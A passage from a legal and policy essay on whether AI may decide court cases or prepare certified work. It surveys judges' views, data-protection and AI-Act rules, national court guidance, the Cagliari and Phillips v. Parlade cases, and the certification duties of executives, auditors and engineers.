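Judges in common-law countries also make law, because their decisions on hard questions bind later courts. Reed's example was an 87-page ruling on the legal meaning of "woman", a question he said had "no mathematical solution". D'Amato's thought experiment excludes such cases because he assumes that existing law already contains every answer.

In Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), the law professor Ryan Calo objects that past judges were sometimes wrong and that AI judges could stop the law from changing. A system that had learned only from old rulings might repeat a doctrine that later judges would have overturned. Volokh argues in his article that AI could eventually develop the law as well as apply it, but he conceded to Axios that developing the law might still require human judges.

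Courts could keep that task for people and automate the rest, although they cannot always tell in advance which cases will matter. Steven Orton's small claim against Barclays reached the Court of Appeal over the meaning of "behaved unreasonably". It could not have done so if an AI court had decided it with no appeal to a person. If parties could appeal to a person, the higher courts would still hear the disputes that somebody thought worth pursuing, though perhaps fewer of them if an appeal cost much more than the original decision.

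How far courts should go in using AI is also a political choice. Lord Briggs, a senior British judge, thinks judges should not make it themselves. Burges Salmon's *AI and the civil justice system* reports that he told an audience that what courts use AI for is ultimately a democratic question. Even if software won Volokh's contest, a legislature or constitution would still have to give it authority.

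### Consistency, cost and delay

Supporters of AI judges expect them to treat like cases alike. Two human judges may reach different results on the same facts, and a litigant has little control over which of them hears the case. D'Amato stipulates that his computer avoids this problem. Present-day language models are not automatically consistent, since a change of wording can change the answer. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, worries about how readily they withdraw or qualify a confident answer when someone challenges it.

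Consistency is also a drawback when the system is wrong. A system that misreads a rule decides every case under that rule wrongly, whereas the mistakes of 100 judges who each misread a different rule affect scattered groups of people. The system's error may be easier to find, and the operator can correct it everywhere at once, but only if somebody is looking for it.

The argument from cost is stronger, because many people with good claims never get a decision. Lord Briggs (2026) describes very poor access to justice for small and moderate civil claims in England and Wales. Lawyers cost too much relative to what is at stake, and a losing party may have to pay the other side's costs. Orton dropped his claim because of the cost of a barrister.

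Those who do sue may wait a long time. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) report record backlogs in the tribunals that hear appeals against official decisions, and ask whether AI is contributing to rising caseloads. People can now draft a claim with a chatbot in minutes. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of such claims and thinks the civil courts will be overwhelmed unless they automate their response. If AI is adding to caseloads, it is helping to cause the delay that people cite as a reason for AI judges, and cheaper decisions could attract still more claims. Some of these claims will be hopeless, but others will come from people who previously had no practical way to sue, so a longer queue would partly reflect better access to the courts.

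Where people would otherwise have no judge, a government could pay for more judges or simplify the procedure instead of using an AI judge. D'Amato's argument applies where a government will do neither, and even there it supports only a system accurate enough to be fair to both parties.

### Consent and small disputes

Several senior British judges now accept that AI might decide some cases. In June 2026 the High Court judge Joanna Smith said that it could settle straightforward matters such as traffic or parking disputes, according to Janes (2026), in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*. In a speech that November, Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, suggested experimenting with AI in low-value civil disputes and letting parties agree to have it determine a particular class of case, according to Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*. He noted that human rights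 law already allows people to waive parts of the right to a fair trial if they do so voluntarily and with proper information.

Sales described a second model, which does not depend on consent. AI would make the first decision in fields such as planning, regulation or welfare, and a human court could review it. He regards serious criminal cases as "a very different matter". Someone who has just lost a welfare benefit may lack the time or confidence to ask a court to review the decision.

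Sir Geoffrey Vos, as head of civil justice in England and Wales, put more weight on consent. In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, Vos (2026) says he thinks courts should not impose machine-made decisions on anyone who has not given fully informed consent. He predicts that litigants will come to trust such decisions once they prove at least as reliable as human ones, and that many will then prefer an answer within minutes, at little or no cost, to waiting months or years for a judge. He expects this to begin with largely arithmetical questions, such as compensation for injuries or the value of shares.

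Vos cites eBay as evidence that people already accept automated decisions. It resolves 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them reportedly without human involvement. The comparison supports his prediction for small purchases, where the parties have signed up to the platform's rules, but it is little evidence of how a parent would react to an automated custody order. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims* reports that Vos had earlier warned that the public would not accept a fully automated justice system. Vos's two views are compatible if acceptance depends on the kind of case. Sumption is more pessimistic and thinks that people will always take a defeat better from a human being.

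Requiring consent answers part of the objection from dignity, since a litigant who wants a human judge can have one. It does less for people who now get no decision, because both sides have to agree and a builder who expects to lose has reason to insist on a slow and expensive hearing. Consent also means less if the human alternative is very poor. A claimant who must choose between an AI decision today and a judge in two years may agree without thinking the AI procedure fair, and a government that wanted to save money could push claimants into that choice by letting the queue for judges grow.

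### Judges who lose the skill to check

People who oppose AI judges usually still allow AI to help human ones. Sales fears that this help will gradually make judges less able to supervise the AI. Lawyers learn by reading dozens of cases, writing poor drafts and having someone more experienced criticize them. If AI does this work, a firm may become more productive this year but have no experts in ten years. Judges could likewise lose their skills if they stop researching and writing for themselves. Courts would then require a person to check every AI judgment while removing the training that person needs to check it well.

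His remedy is to train some lawyers and judges without AI, so that a smaller but more expert group can supervise it. A reader commenting on Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) objects that juniors will need AI skills, and that assessing AI output takes the same kind of judgment as assessing other research. The second point may be true for someone who already knows what a good answer looks like. Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead on AI, defended using ChatGPT to write part of a judgment on the ground that he knew the answer and could recognize an acceptable one, but a judge who had never done the task without AI could not make that defence.

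Volokh is less troubled by the need for editors. He would compare AI-drafted legal briefs with and without human editing. If a panel of judges could find no difference, the cost of editing might no longer be justified. Courts could apply the same test to draft opinions. But the panel's judges would have decades of experience, and if people stop acquiring that experience, there will be no comparable panel to test later versions of the software.

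### Whether AI should only assist

The judiciary of England and Wales allows AI to assist judges but not to determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning. Under its October 2026 position statement, described in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

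Many lawyers reason that since AI cannot replace judges, it may only assist them, and they treat this as the cautious option. The conclusion does not follow. If a system is too unreliable to decide cases, its drafts are safe only if the judge notices the mistakes, and judges may be worst at noticing them in the tasks where people most need help. A court may also test an assistant less than it would test a replacement, because it counts on the judge to catch errors. If the judge then stops checking, the court has delegated the decision to the AI without saying so and with weaker safeguards.

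Sales warns that automation bias will grow as AI seems more reliable, until human reviewers approve whatever it produces. Vos calls the line between assisted and machine-made decisions the problem he finds hardest, and expects that a judge with 1,000 AI decisions to approve will come under pressure to approve them. Skimming them at five minutes each would take more than 80 hours.

An AI draft can also influence a judge in ways that are harder to see than a rushed signature. In Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence*, the senior judge Dame Victoria Sharp describes attractive AI-written wording that "subtly narrows the judge's own analysis". A judge may read the whole draft and still not think of an argument it left out.

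One response is to divide the work by task. AI could transcribe hearings, schedule cases and organize files without addressing the merits of a case. Summaries are riskier because they leave things out, and a complete draft judgment is riskiest because it contains an answer to every question the judge is supposed to consider. In *The thinking judge cannot be automated*, the retired Los Angeles judge John Kralik (2026) argues that judges must personally read the key pleadings and evidence, assess credibility, and write the essential parts of their decisions.

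Kralik's rule would give up much of the time that AI could save, so courts with long backlogs may not accept it. If they don't, openly letting AI decide simple disputes could be safer than having judges supervise it in name only. A legislature that authorized AI to decide parking disputes would have to specify how accurate the system must be, who answers for its mistakes and how a driver can reach a human judge. A court that lets a judge sign hundreds of AI drafts a day can avoid settling any of these points.

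## Decisions the law reserves to judges and officials

In 1978, France limited what a computer may contribute to a court decision. Under Article 2 of the law, whose final text is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), no court decision that involves an appraisal of human conduct may rest on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. An administrative or private decision of the same kind may not have such processing as its *only* basis. An official, unlike a judge, could therefore weigh a computer-generated profile along with other evidence.

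The rule is strict but narrow. Suppose software examined photographs of the leaking roof and concluded that the builder had laid the tiles badly. Deciding whether the builder took reasonable care is an appraisal of conduct, but Article 2 would not apply because the software had not profiled the builder. It would apply if the software rated the builder's honesty from past lawsuits and the judge relied on the rating.

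In 2018 the French parliament modernized the wording. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which the committee adopted, refers to processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of someone's personality. It keeps the stricter rule for courts, and the present statute has nearly the same wording. The rule does not apply to a judge who asks a chatbot to summarize a contract, but it may apply to a judge who asks which parent seems more dependable.

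American courts, by contrast, have allowed judges to consider profiles in sentencing. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* (Ashraf, 2025) describes a Wisconsin defendant who learned that COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, had influenced his sentence. The company refused to disclose how the program worked, calling it a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the scores do not determine the sentence. A Kansas appeal court held in 2017 that a defendant must at least see the full risk assessment on which the judge relied. Disclosure should not be an issue at sentencing in France, because judges there may not base a sentence on such a score.

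### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many more decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. A benefit refusal or a judgment against someone has legal effects, and the refusal of an online loan application is a standard example of a similar effect. The article protects only human beings, so a company that lost a case decided by an AI court could not invoke it.

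European data protection authorities advise that a decision is still "solely" automated if a human gives it only token approval, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it. An official who signs hundreds of AI drafts a day without reading them would therefore still be issuing automated decisions. The person affected would find this hard to prove, because the letter would carry an official's name whether or not the official had read it.

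Article 22 permits an automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorizes it. In cases of contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not list them. The parallel EU directive on policing and criminal justice does require at least a right to human intervention.

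Article 22 therefore does not prevent a member state from passing a law that lets software decide small claims, although the state's own constitution might. The state would have to provide safeguards, and it would have to meet stricter conditions for health records and other sensitive data, which come up often in benefit and custody cases.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would lack legal protection, because the bureau would say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

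The same reasoning could apply to AI-drafted decisions. If officials adopt nearly every draft a system produces, the draft may be the real decision. The court did not go that far. The case involved a private lender, and the court did not specify how heavily someone must rely on a score. Judges, unlike lenders, must also give reasons. But the ruling makes it harder to argue that a human signature always takes a decision outside Article 22.

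In February 2025 the court added that a person who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The Wisconsin defendant had no equivalent right against the makers of COMPAS.

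In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. Under the proposed text, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help lenders and insurers more than courts and agencies, which would still need a law authorizing the automation.

### Automated decisions by officials

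Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a specific legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has a margin of assessment when the courts will largely respect its judgment in applying an open standard, such as whether a candidate's exam answer was good enough.

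This rule allows somewhat more than the automation of mechanical decisions, although people often summarize it that way. German courts fully review how authorities apply most open standards and treat those standards as having one correct answer, so the authorities have no margin of assessment. On the wording alone, a legislature could therefore let software decide whether a business owner is "reliable", even though that requires judgment.

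Under German tax law, the tax office may issue an assessment automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle the case, such as when the taxpayer has written in the free-text box of the return. The general law also requires authorities to consider relevant facts that a citizen provides and the automatic procedure would miss. These rules protect people who know they have something unusual to report.

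France also allows automated administrative decisions, but requires authorities to explain them. According to AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, an authority must state that it used an algorithm and release the algorithm's rules on request. An amendment to the 2018 revision of the data law, published by the Assemblée nationale, proposed that authorities must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. Its stated purpose was to keep authorities from using algorithms they can no longer control or explain, and it gave deep learning as an example. The law now contains this duty to explain. Also in 2018, the Constitutional Council ruled that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

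A language model that is no longer being trained does not revise its own rules, so it might satisfy the Constitutional Council. The duty to explain would be harder to meet. The model can write a fluent justification for refusing a benefit, but the authority would have to show that the justification describes how the model reached the refusal.

The United Kingdom loosened its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organization no longer needs a contract, explicit consent or a specific law to make significant automated decisions, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may make regulations on what that phrase covers.

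A British public body needs a legal power to decide by machine, and some have had one for a long time. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions and issue certificates in place of an official, as long as an official is responsible for operating it. Someone is therefore answerable for the system, but the Act does not require anyone to look at the individual claim.

### Whether the EU AI Act bans automated judging

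Lawyers often describe the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, as a ban on AI judges. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* (Strikaitė-Latušinskaja, 2025) concludes that the European framework "firmly excludes autonomous AI judges". Ashraf more cautiously writes that the Act "appears to endorse" AI as support but not as a substitute for a judge's conscience or interpretation.

Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices, including social scoring and predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime, but it does not ban automated judging. Annex III classes systems as high-risk if they are meant to "assist a judicial authority" with legal research, interpreting the evidence or the law, or applying the law to a case. It treats similar systems in alternative dispute resolution the same way. Systems for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments,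 are not classed as high-risk.

High-risk systems are legal if they meet certain conditions. Developers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Under Article 14 they must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. A person can oversee a system in this way without deciding each case. For example, a court official who monitored error rates in 1,000 automated parking decisions and could switch the system off would be exercising some oversight.

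Article 14 requires separate human verification of AI output only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja reads the article more broadly, as forbidding any decision based only on AI output without separate human verification. But the EU legislature could have extended this requirement to courts and did not.

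The Act comes closest to a ban in recital 61, part of its preamble: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law, but the Court of Justice has held that they have no binding force of their own. A judge could use recital 61 to interpret "assist" or "oversight", but would find it harder to derive a prohibition from it, because no article contains one.

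Another difficulty is that the annex lists systems that assist a judge as high-risk, and a system that replaces the judge does not, in ordinary language, assist one. If the annex left it out, the duties that apply to a research tool would not apply to the riskiest use of AI in a courtroom. A court would probably reject that result and hold that a replacement is also high-risk, which would mean the system is regulated but not banned.

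The common claim is therefore wrong about the AI Act, although it may be roughly right about Europe. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja has better support in national constitutions. The article reads Article 109 of Lithuania's constitution as giving the administration of justice exclusively to judges, and Germany's Basic Law also entrusts judicial power to judges. Governments meeting in the Council of the EU declared in 2020 that a human must always make court decisions, but their conclusions are not legislation. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI requires the states that join it to protect judicial independence and access to remedies, but it does not regulate judging as such. A country that wanted an AI small-claims court would have to change its own law, and perhaps its constitution, and then defend the result under the right to a fair trial.

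An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI systems used in courts to 2 December 2027. Until then, a court that buys drafting software must comply with data protection law and national rules, but its supplier does not have to meet the Act's requirements for accuracy and oversight.

### Rules that name the judge

Italy's AI law of September 2025 is much more direct. When courts use AI, Article 15 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting the law, applying it, evaluating facts and evidence, and issuing the ruling. Together, these four operations make up a judgment. The law lets the Ministry of Justice regulate AI for organizing the courts and for ancillary administrative work. It does not expressly forbid a judge to read an AI draft before deciding, so the hard question is how much of a draft a judge can adopt and still be the one who decided.

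China reached a similar position earlier. In an opinion of December 2022, the Supreme People's Court instructed courts that AI must not replace judges, however far the technology advances. AI results may serve only as a reference, the judge remains responsible, and users may decline AI help or stop using it at any time. The clause on future technology is unusual because it rules out the argument that a good enough system should be allowed to decide. AI can still influence a judge who keeps the power to decide. The opinion allows courts to use AI to supervise judges as well as help them, and Strikaitė-Latušinskaja cites an account of Chinese software that issues "abnormal judgment warnings" when a ruling departs from earlier cases. A judge who has to explain every warning to a superior may find it easier to follow the software.

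Kralik (2026) concludes in *Keep humans on the bench* that California law limits judging to humans. Kralik notes that the state constitution refers to judges as persons who must already have been members of the bar or judges, and that the civil procedure code gives them a "duty" to decide cases. No court has yet ruled on this, but software seems unlikely to qualify for the office under that wording. Even when the parties agree to a temporary judge, the constitution requires that judge to be a member of the bar.

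The qualification rule does not settle how much work a qualified judge may delegate. California judges already use research attorneys to draft rulings, and the rule does not distinguish an attorney's draft from a program's. On delegation, Kralik relies on the duty to "hear" and decide, which is a plausible but less certain reading.

The English position is set by policy rather than an act of Parliament. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), dated 9 October, sets expectations for the senior judges and officials who introduce AI, and accompanies separate guidance for individual judges. A central steering group is the only route for approving and overseeing new tools, according to Legal Cheek, and the judge "remains fully accountable". Parliament could still authorize automated decisions in some class of case, and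 a breach of the statement would not automatically make a judgment invalid.

The distinction between supporting a judge's reasoning and displacing it is already becoming hard to maintain in immigration tribunals. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges are not allowed to use AI for analysis, but may use it to list the issues in dispute, put that list into a decision template, and check whether a finished decision has left anything out. Identifying the issues is often a large part of analysing a case, and a judge may not notice an issue that the software has omitted.

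Other courts set different limits. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, which does not "presently" use AI for decisions or reasons because AI "does not engage in a reasoning process". Evidence that a system does reason would weaken this objection, but not the Chinese rule. In India, the Gujarat High Court prohibits AI for drafting orders or sentencing but permits "support in drafting", according to Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*. Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, finds AI most acceptable for acquiring information, less so for proposing outcomes, and least so for formulating a judge's reasons, according to the Supreme Court of Singapore's summary of his speech, *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026).

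### How courts apply the line

Judges have had few chances to enforce these rules, partly because litigants rarely learn how a judge prepared a ruling. In June 2024, according to Strikaitė-Latušinskaja, a Dutch court in Gelderland voluntarily disclosed that it had asked ChatGPT about the lifespan of solar panels and the price of electricity to estimate damages. The court decided the case itself, but the parties had to contest figures that ChatGPT gave without sources. A rule that reserves only the final decision to a human judge would not prevent courts from using such figures.

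An Italian judge accidentally disclosed AI use by leaving part of a chatbot's reply in a ruling against a local company. UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge’s dialogue with AI*, which relies on a report by the Polish outlet Interia, describes the small civil case in Oristano, Sardinia. In the fragment, the chatbot offered to word a paragraph in the style of a judgment, in line with the chosen approach. The company appealed, alleging improper use of AI.

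The Court of Appeal in Cagliari upheld the ruling. It accepted that a judge may not delegate powers that the law reserves to judges. But it held that traces of a conversation with a chatbot did not prove that the judge had delegated the interpretation of the law, the assessment of the evidence or the final decision. It considered the AI's role secondary. The company has appealed to Italy's Supreme Court.

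The judge may have pasted the sentence after settling the outcome and asking the chatbot only for better wording, or after picking one of several approaches the chatbot suggested. Only the full conversation would show which. If the losing party must prove that the judge delegated the decision without seeing that conversation, the rule will be very hard to enforce, at least against judges who delete the chatbot's remarks before signing. Requiring judges to keep and disclose these conversations would help, although judges would object to showing the parties their private deliberations.

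In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Full Federal Court held by two to one that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The letter had named a lump sum that would settle a taxpayer's debt, interest included. He paid it, and the office later demanded more interest. Under the ruling, the letter did not bind the office. A country that authorizes automated decisions by statute can avoid this by making the output binding on the authority.

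In *Phillips v. Parlade*, T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in his Nevada divorce, used a similar argument against Judge Mari Parlade, who had denied five of his motions together as frivolous. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, she denied them because they lacked the phrase "Memorandum of Points and Authorities", which the local rules require. Phillips said the phrase was there, but not in capital letters. He inferred that software had searched for the capitalized version and that the judge had never checked. This is weak evidence of AI, since a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake, and a language model would normally recognize the phrase in either form.

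Phillips sued Parlade in federal court. American judges have absolute immunity from such suits for their judicial acts, even malicious ones. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) the Supreme Court protected a judge who had approved the sterilization of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. Judges lose this immunity only if the act was not judicial or they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling made by AI without human thought is not a judicial act.

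On 12 August 2026 the federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed Phillips's case for good. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, quotes the test she applied, under which a court considers whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether the events took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case pending before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal judicial function, and Phillips did not allege that anything happened outside chambers. He also cited no authority that using AI removes a judge's jurisdiction. The alleged use of AI made no difference because none of the four factors concerns how the judge reached the ruling.

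The case complicates the argument that people should decide because they have something to lose. The law protects judges from paying damages for careless decisions so that they can rule without fear of the losing side. An appeal can correct a bad ruling whether a person or an AI system made it. The personal risks for a human judge are discipline, removal from office and a damaged reputation.

Navarro did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. Navarro also did not hold that a judge may lawfully or ethically delegate a ruling to AI, or that such a ruling would be upheld on appeal. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that Eugene Volokh, who drew attention to the decision, made the same point and noted that litigants can still appeal in state court or file a disciplinary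 complaint. If a state appeal court found that a judge had delegated an order entirely, it would have to decide whether the order was void from the start or valid until reversed. That question was irrelevant in the federal case because the judge was immune.

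## Who may sign a compliance certificate

American judges are immune from damages for careless rulings, but people who sign compliance certificates rarely have that protection. Laws on certificates usually specify who must sign, what the signature asserts and what happens if the assertion is false. They specify much less about how the signatory must reach the answer, which leaves room for the signatory to use AI.

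### Executives who certify company accounts

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to personally certify its financial reports.

The officers sign two certificates. The U.S. Code (2010) sets out the longer one, under section 302 of the Act. In it, the officers state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact and fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate. They must have evaluated these controls within the previous 90 days and told the auditors about any significant weakness.

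The shorter certificate, under section 906, carries the criminal penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Securities and commodities fraud* provisions, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

An executive who certifies accounts without knowing that they contain an AI system's mistake has not committed this crime. Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. The executive may still lose money. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, section 304 makes both officers repay the bonuses and the profits on company shares that they received in the year after the faulty report came out. A federal appeal court held in 2016 that the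 misconduct need not be their own. An accidental error by a model might not count as misconduct, but since 2023 the American stock exchanges have required listed companies to reclaim executives' incentive pay that was based on wrong figures, regardless of fault.

Neither certificate restricts who or what may prepare the figures. The "reasonable basis" that Sampath expects an officer to have is an inference from the words "reviewed" and "knowledge", and is not stated in either provision. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, an older legal commentary, reads "reviewed" to mean that the officers have read and understood the whole filing and can give a basis for believing each statement in it. On that reading, an officer who could say only that the model had produced the number would not have reviewed it properly.

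The statements about controls may matter more. Sampath describes a client that automated its approval of payments. Every payment met the system's rules, but the software did not check the underlying data, which were wrong, so the company overpaid some suppliers and underpaid others. An officer who certifies that such a control is effective is vouching for the software's design, even if the officer has never seen any of its output.

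### The auditor's opinion

An outside auditor then gives an opinion on the accounts. For an American public company, only an accounting firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors, may issue the opinion, and the firm signs it. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 also requires the individual in charge of the audit to sign by name on the firm's behalf. Under the Act, being named does not in itself expose that person to extra civil liability. But a qualified auditor at the firm who knowingly *or recklessly* causes the report to contain something materially misleading commits a crime punishable by a fine. A partner who signed an AI draft without reading it might be reckless even without knowing it was wrong. The American executive's certificate has no criminal penalty for recklessness.

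In the United States, the PCAOB can fine auditors and bar them from audit work. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 407 actions over audits up to the end of 2025, against 340 individuals and 292 firms. The median fine was $20,000 for a firm and zero for an individual. Under the chair who served from 2022 to July 2025, the medians rose to $75,000 for firms and $35,000 for individuals. Fines of this size would not deter a large firm, so a ban or a lawsuit is probably the greater threat.

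The attestation standards that govern SOC 2 reports do not list the tools that an accounting firm may use to collect its evidence.

Auditors already use AI for some of the testing. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, lists current and potential uses, including matching documents to sampled transactions, checking arithmetic, sorting contracts and automating certain audit procedures. In March 2026 the council became the first audit regulator to publish guidance on such tools. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), which announced the guidance, stresses that "the human auditor is always accountable".

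That sentence establishes who is responsible for the audit, but not how much of it a person must check. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) leaves the amount of human review to professional judgment. If a tool consistently does well in tests and the staff know how to use it, they may review its output less. A firm may even accept a tool that makes more mistakes, as long as the audit as a whole is less likely to miss something important. For example, software could examine all of a company's contracts, though less conclusively than an accountant would examine a sample of 30.

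The guidance also gives the example of an imaginary firm that uses AI to summarize a client's board minutes. The firm still requires an auditor to read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate. This cautious arrangement saves little reading, but the guidance presents it as one possible design, not a requirement.

Another of its examples is a tool that compares each of a company's controls with the criteria and adds up the results. The tool may rate the whole set too highly because nobody instructed it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. It might treat the two lapsed access reviews at Discourse as separate small exceptions, while an auditor might ask whether both had the same cause.

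An AI tool converted the guidance into a page on the council's website. The council warns on the page that no human has verified it and that nobody should treat it as definitive. The PDF remains the official version.

American regulators have written less about AI. Amendments in the Federal Register (2024) cover the use of software to analyse electronic data in audits. They are meant to make it less likely that auditors issue reports without enough evidence to provide "a reasonable basis for the opinion". So the phrase that Sampath applies to executives does appear in the rules for auditors. Another notice in the Federal Register (2024) clarifies that the partner in charge must take due professional care in supervising and reviewing the audit.

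Neither set of changes is specific to AI. According to CalCPA, California's professional body for accountants, the amendments on data analysis provide no safe harbour, meaning no set of steps that guarantees a firm's use of AI is acceptable. Firms assume that the older standards permit AI if they validate it properly. The PCAOB's technology project is still at the research stage, according to its page on *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. The board's new leaders kept the project in May 2026 when they dropped almost every other pending one, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

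*PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job. In a 2025 speech, *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (PCAOB, 2025), a board member complained that the regulator was lagging behind the firms. On 10 November 2026, the board created a "Super Intelligence Unit" in its enforcement division, using the federal government's current term for AI (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). Without an AI standard, firms may discover the limits only when an inspector objects to a finished audit. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, notes that board members have publicly raised this worry about regulation by inspection.

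International standard-setters have also avoided new rules for AI so far. In November 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published the first part of a guide to AI tools. The guide adds no requirements to the board's existing standards, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). The board has also proposed a new definition of audit evidence for digital records. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued its own practice aid in October. According to Bacudo's *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (2026), the aid advises auditors to find out early how much a client relies on AI, since AI may have written part of the accounts under audit.

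The American firm Oath CPAs is testing the limits of these rules. It connects its software directly to clients' accounting and banking systems, tests every transaction instead of a sample, and charges 25% less than traditional firms. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB member who is now the firm's chief assurance officer, calls the approach "machine checking machine" in CFO Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*. A partner who is a certified public accountant still signs the opinion. Ho has a commercial interest in the approach, but she also has concerns about it, mainly invented output and automation bias. The rules described here do not forbid the approach. Whether a given audit complies depends on whether the partner supervised it carefully enough and the evidence supports the opinion.

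### The engineer's seal

Engineers face a stricter test. American states require a licensed professional engineer to sign and seal the plans for many buildings, bridges and public works. The seal means the engineer prepared the plans or was in "responsible charge" of them. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying offers states a model law, which has long defined responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work.

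California's statute defines responsible charge as independent control and direction of the work, using initiative, skill and independent judgment. It adds that the phrase does not refer to financial liability, so a company that promised to pay for every collapsed bridge would not have put anyone in responsible charge of the designs. An audit firm could in theory insure and sign reports it had not read, although it would break its professional standards. California's definition rules out the same practice in engineering.

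California's regulations also require the engineer who signs to be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers about the decisions in the project, in enough detail to show real knowledge of the engineering. If an AI system designed a footbridge, the engineer would have to explain what loads the design assumes, why it uses steel and what the alternatives were. An engineer who had to consult the software to answer would probably not meet this requirement.

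The regulations accept an engineer who "reviewed and approved" the decisions as well as one who made them. The National Society of Professional Engineers, however, does not consider an engineer to be in responsible charge if they only reviewed finished drawings and took no part in developing them. An engineer could meet this standard by setting the design criteria, running the software several times and choosing between the results, but carefully checking a complete AI design would not be enough, even if the design is sound.

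The society's ethics board considered AI in a 2024 opinion about a hypothetical engineer. The engineer used AI drafting tools and gave the plans only a cursory review, and the plans omitted required safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the tools themselves.

An engineer who breaks the rule can lose their licence, and a client can sue them for negligence. Licensing boards also punish engineers for sealing work they did not control, even if it contains no error, so engineers have a reason to take part in the work even if no one would ever find a fault in it.

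### Certifying AI systems themselves

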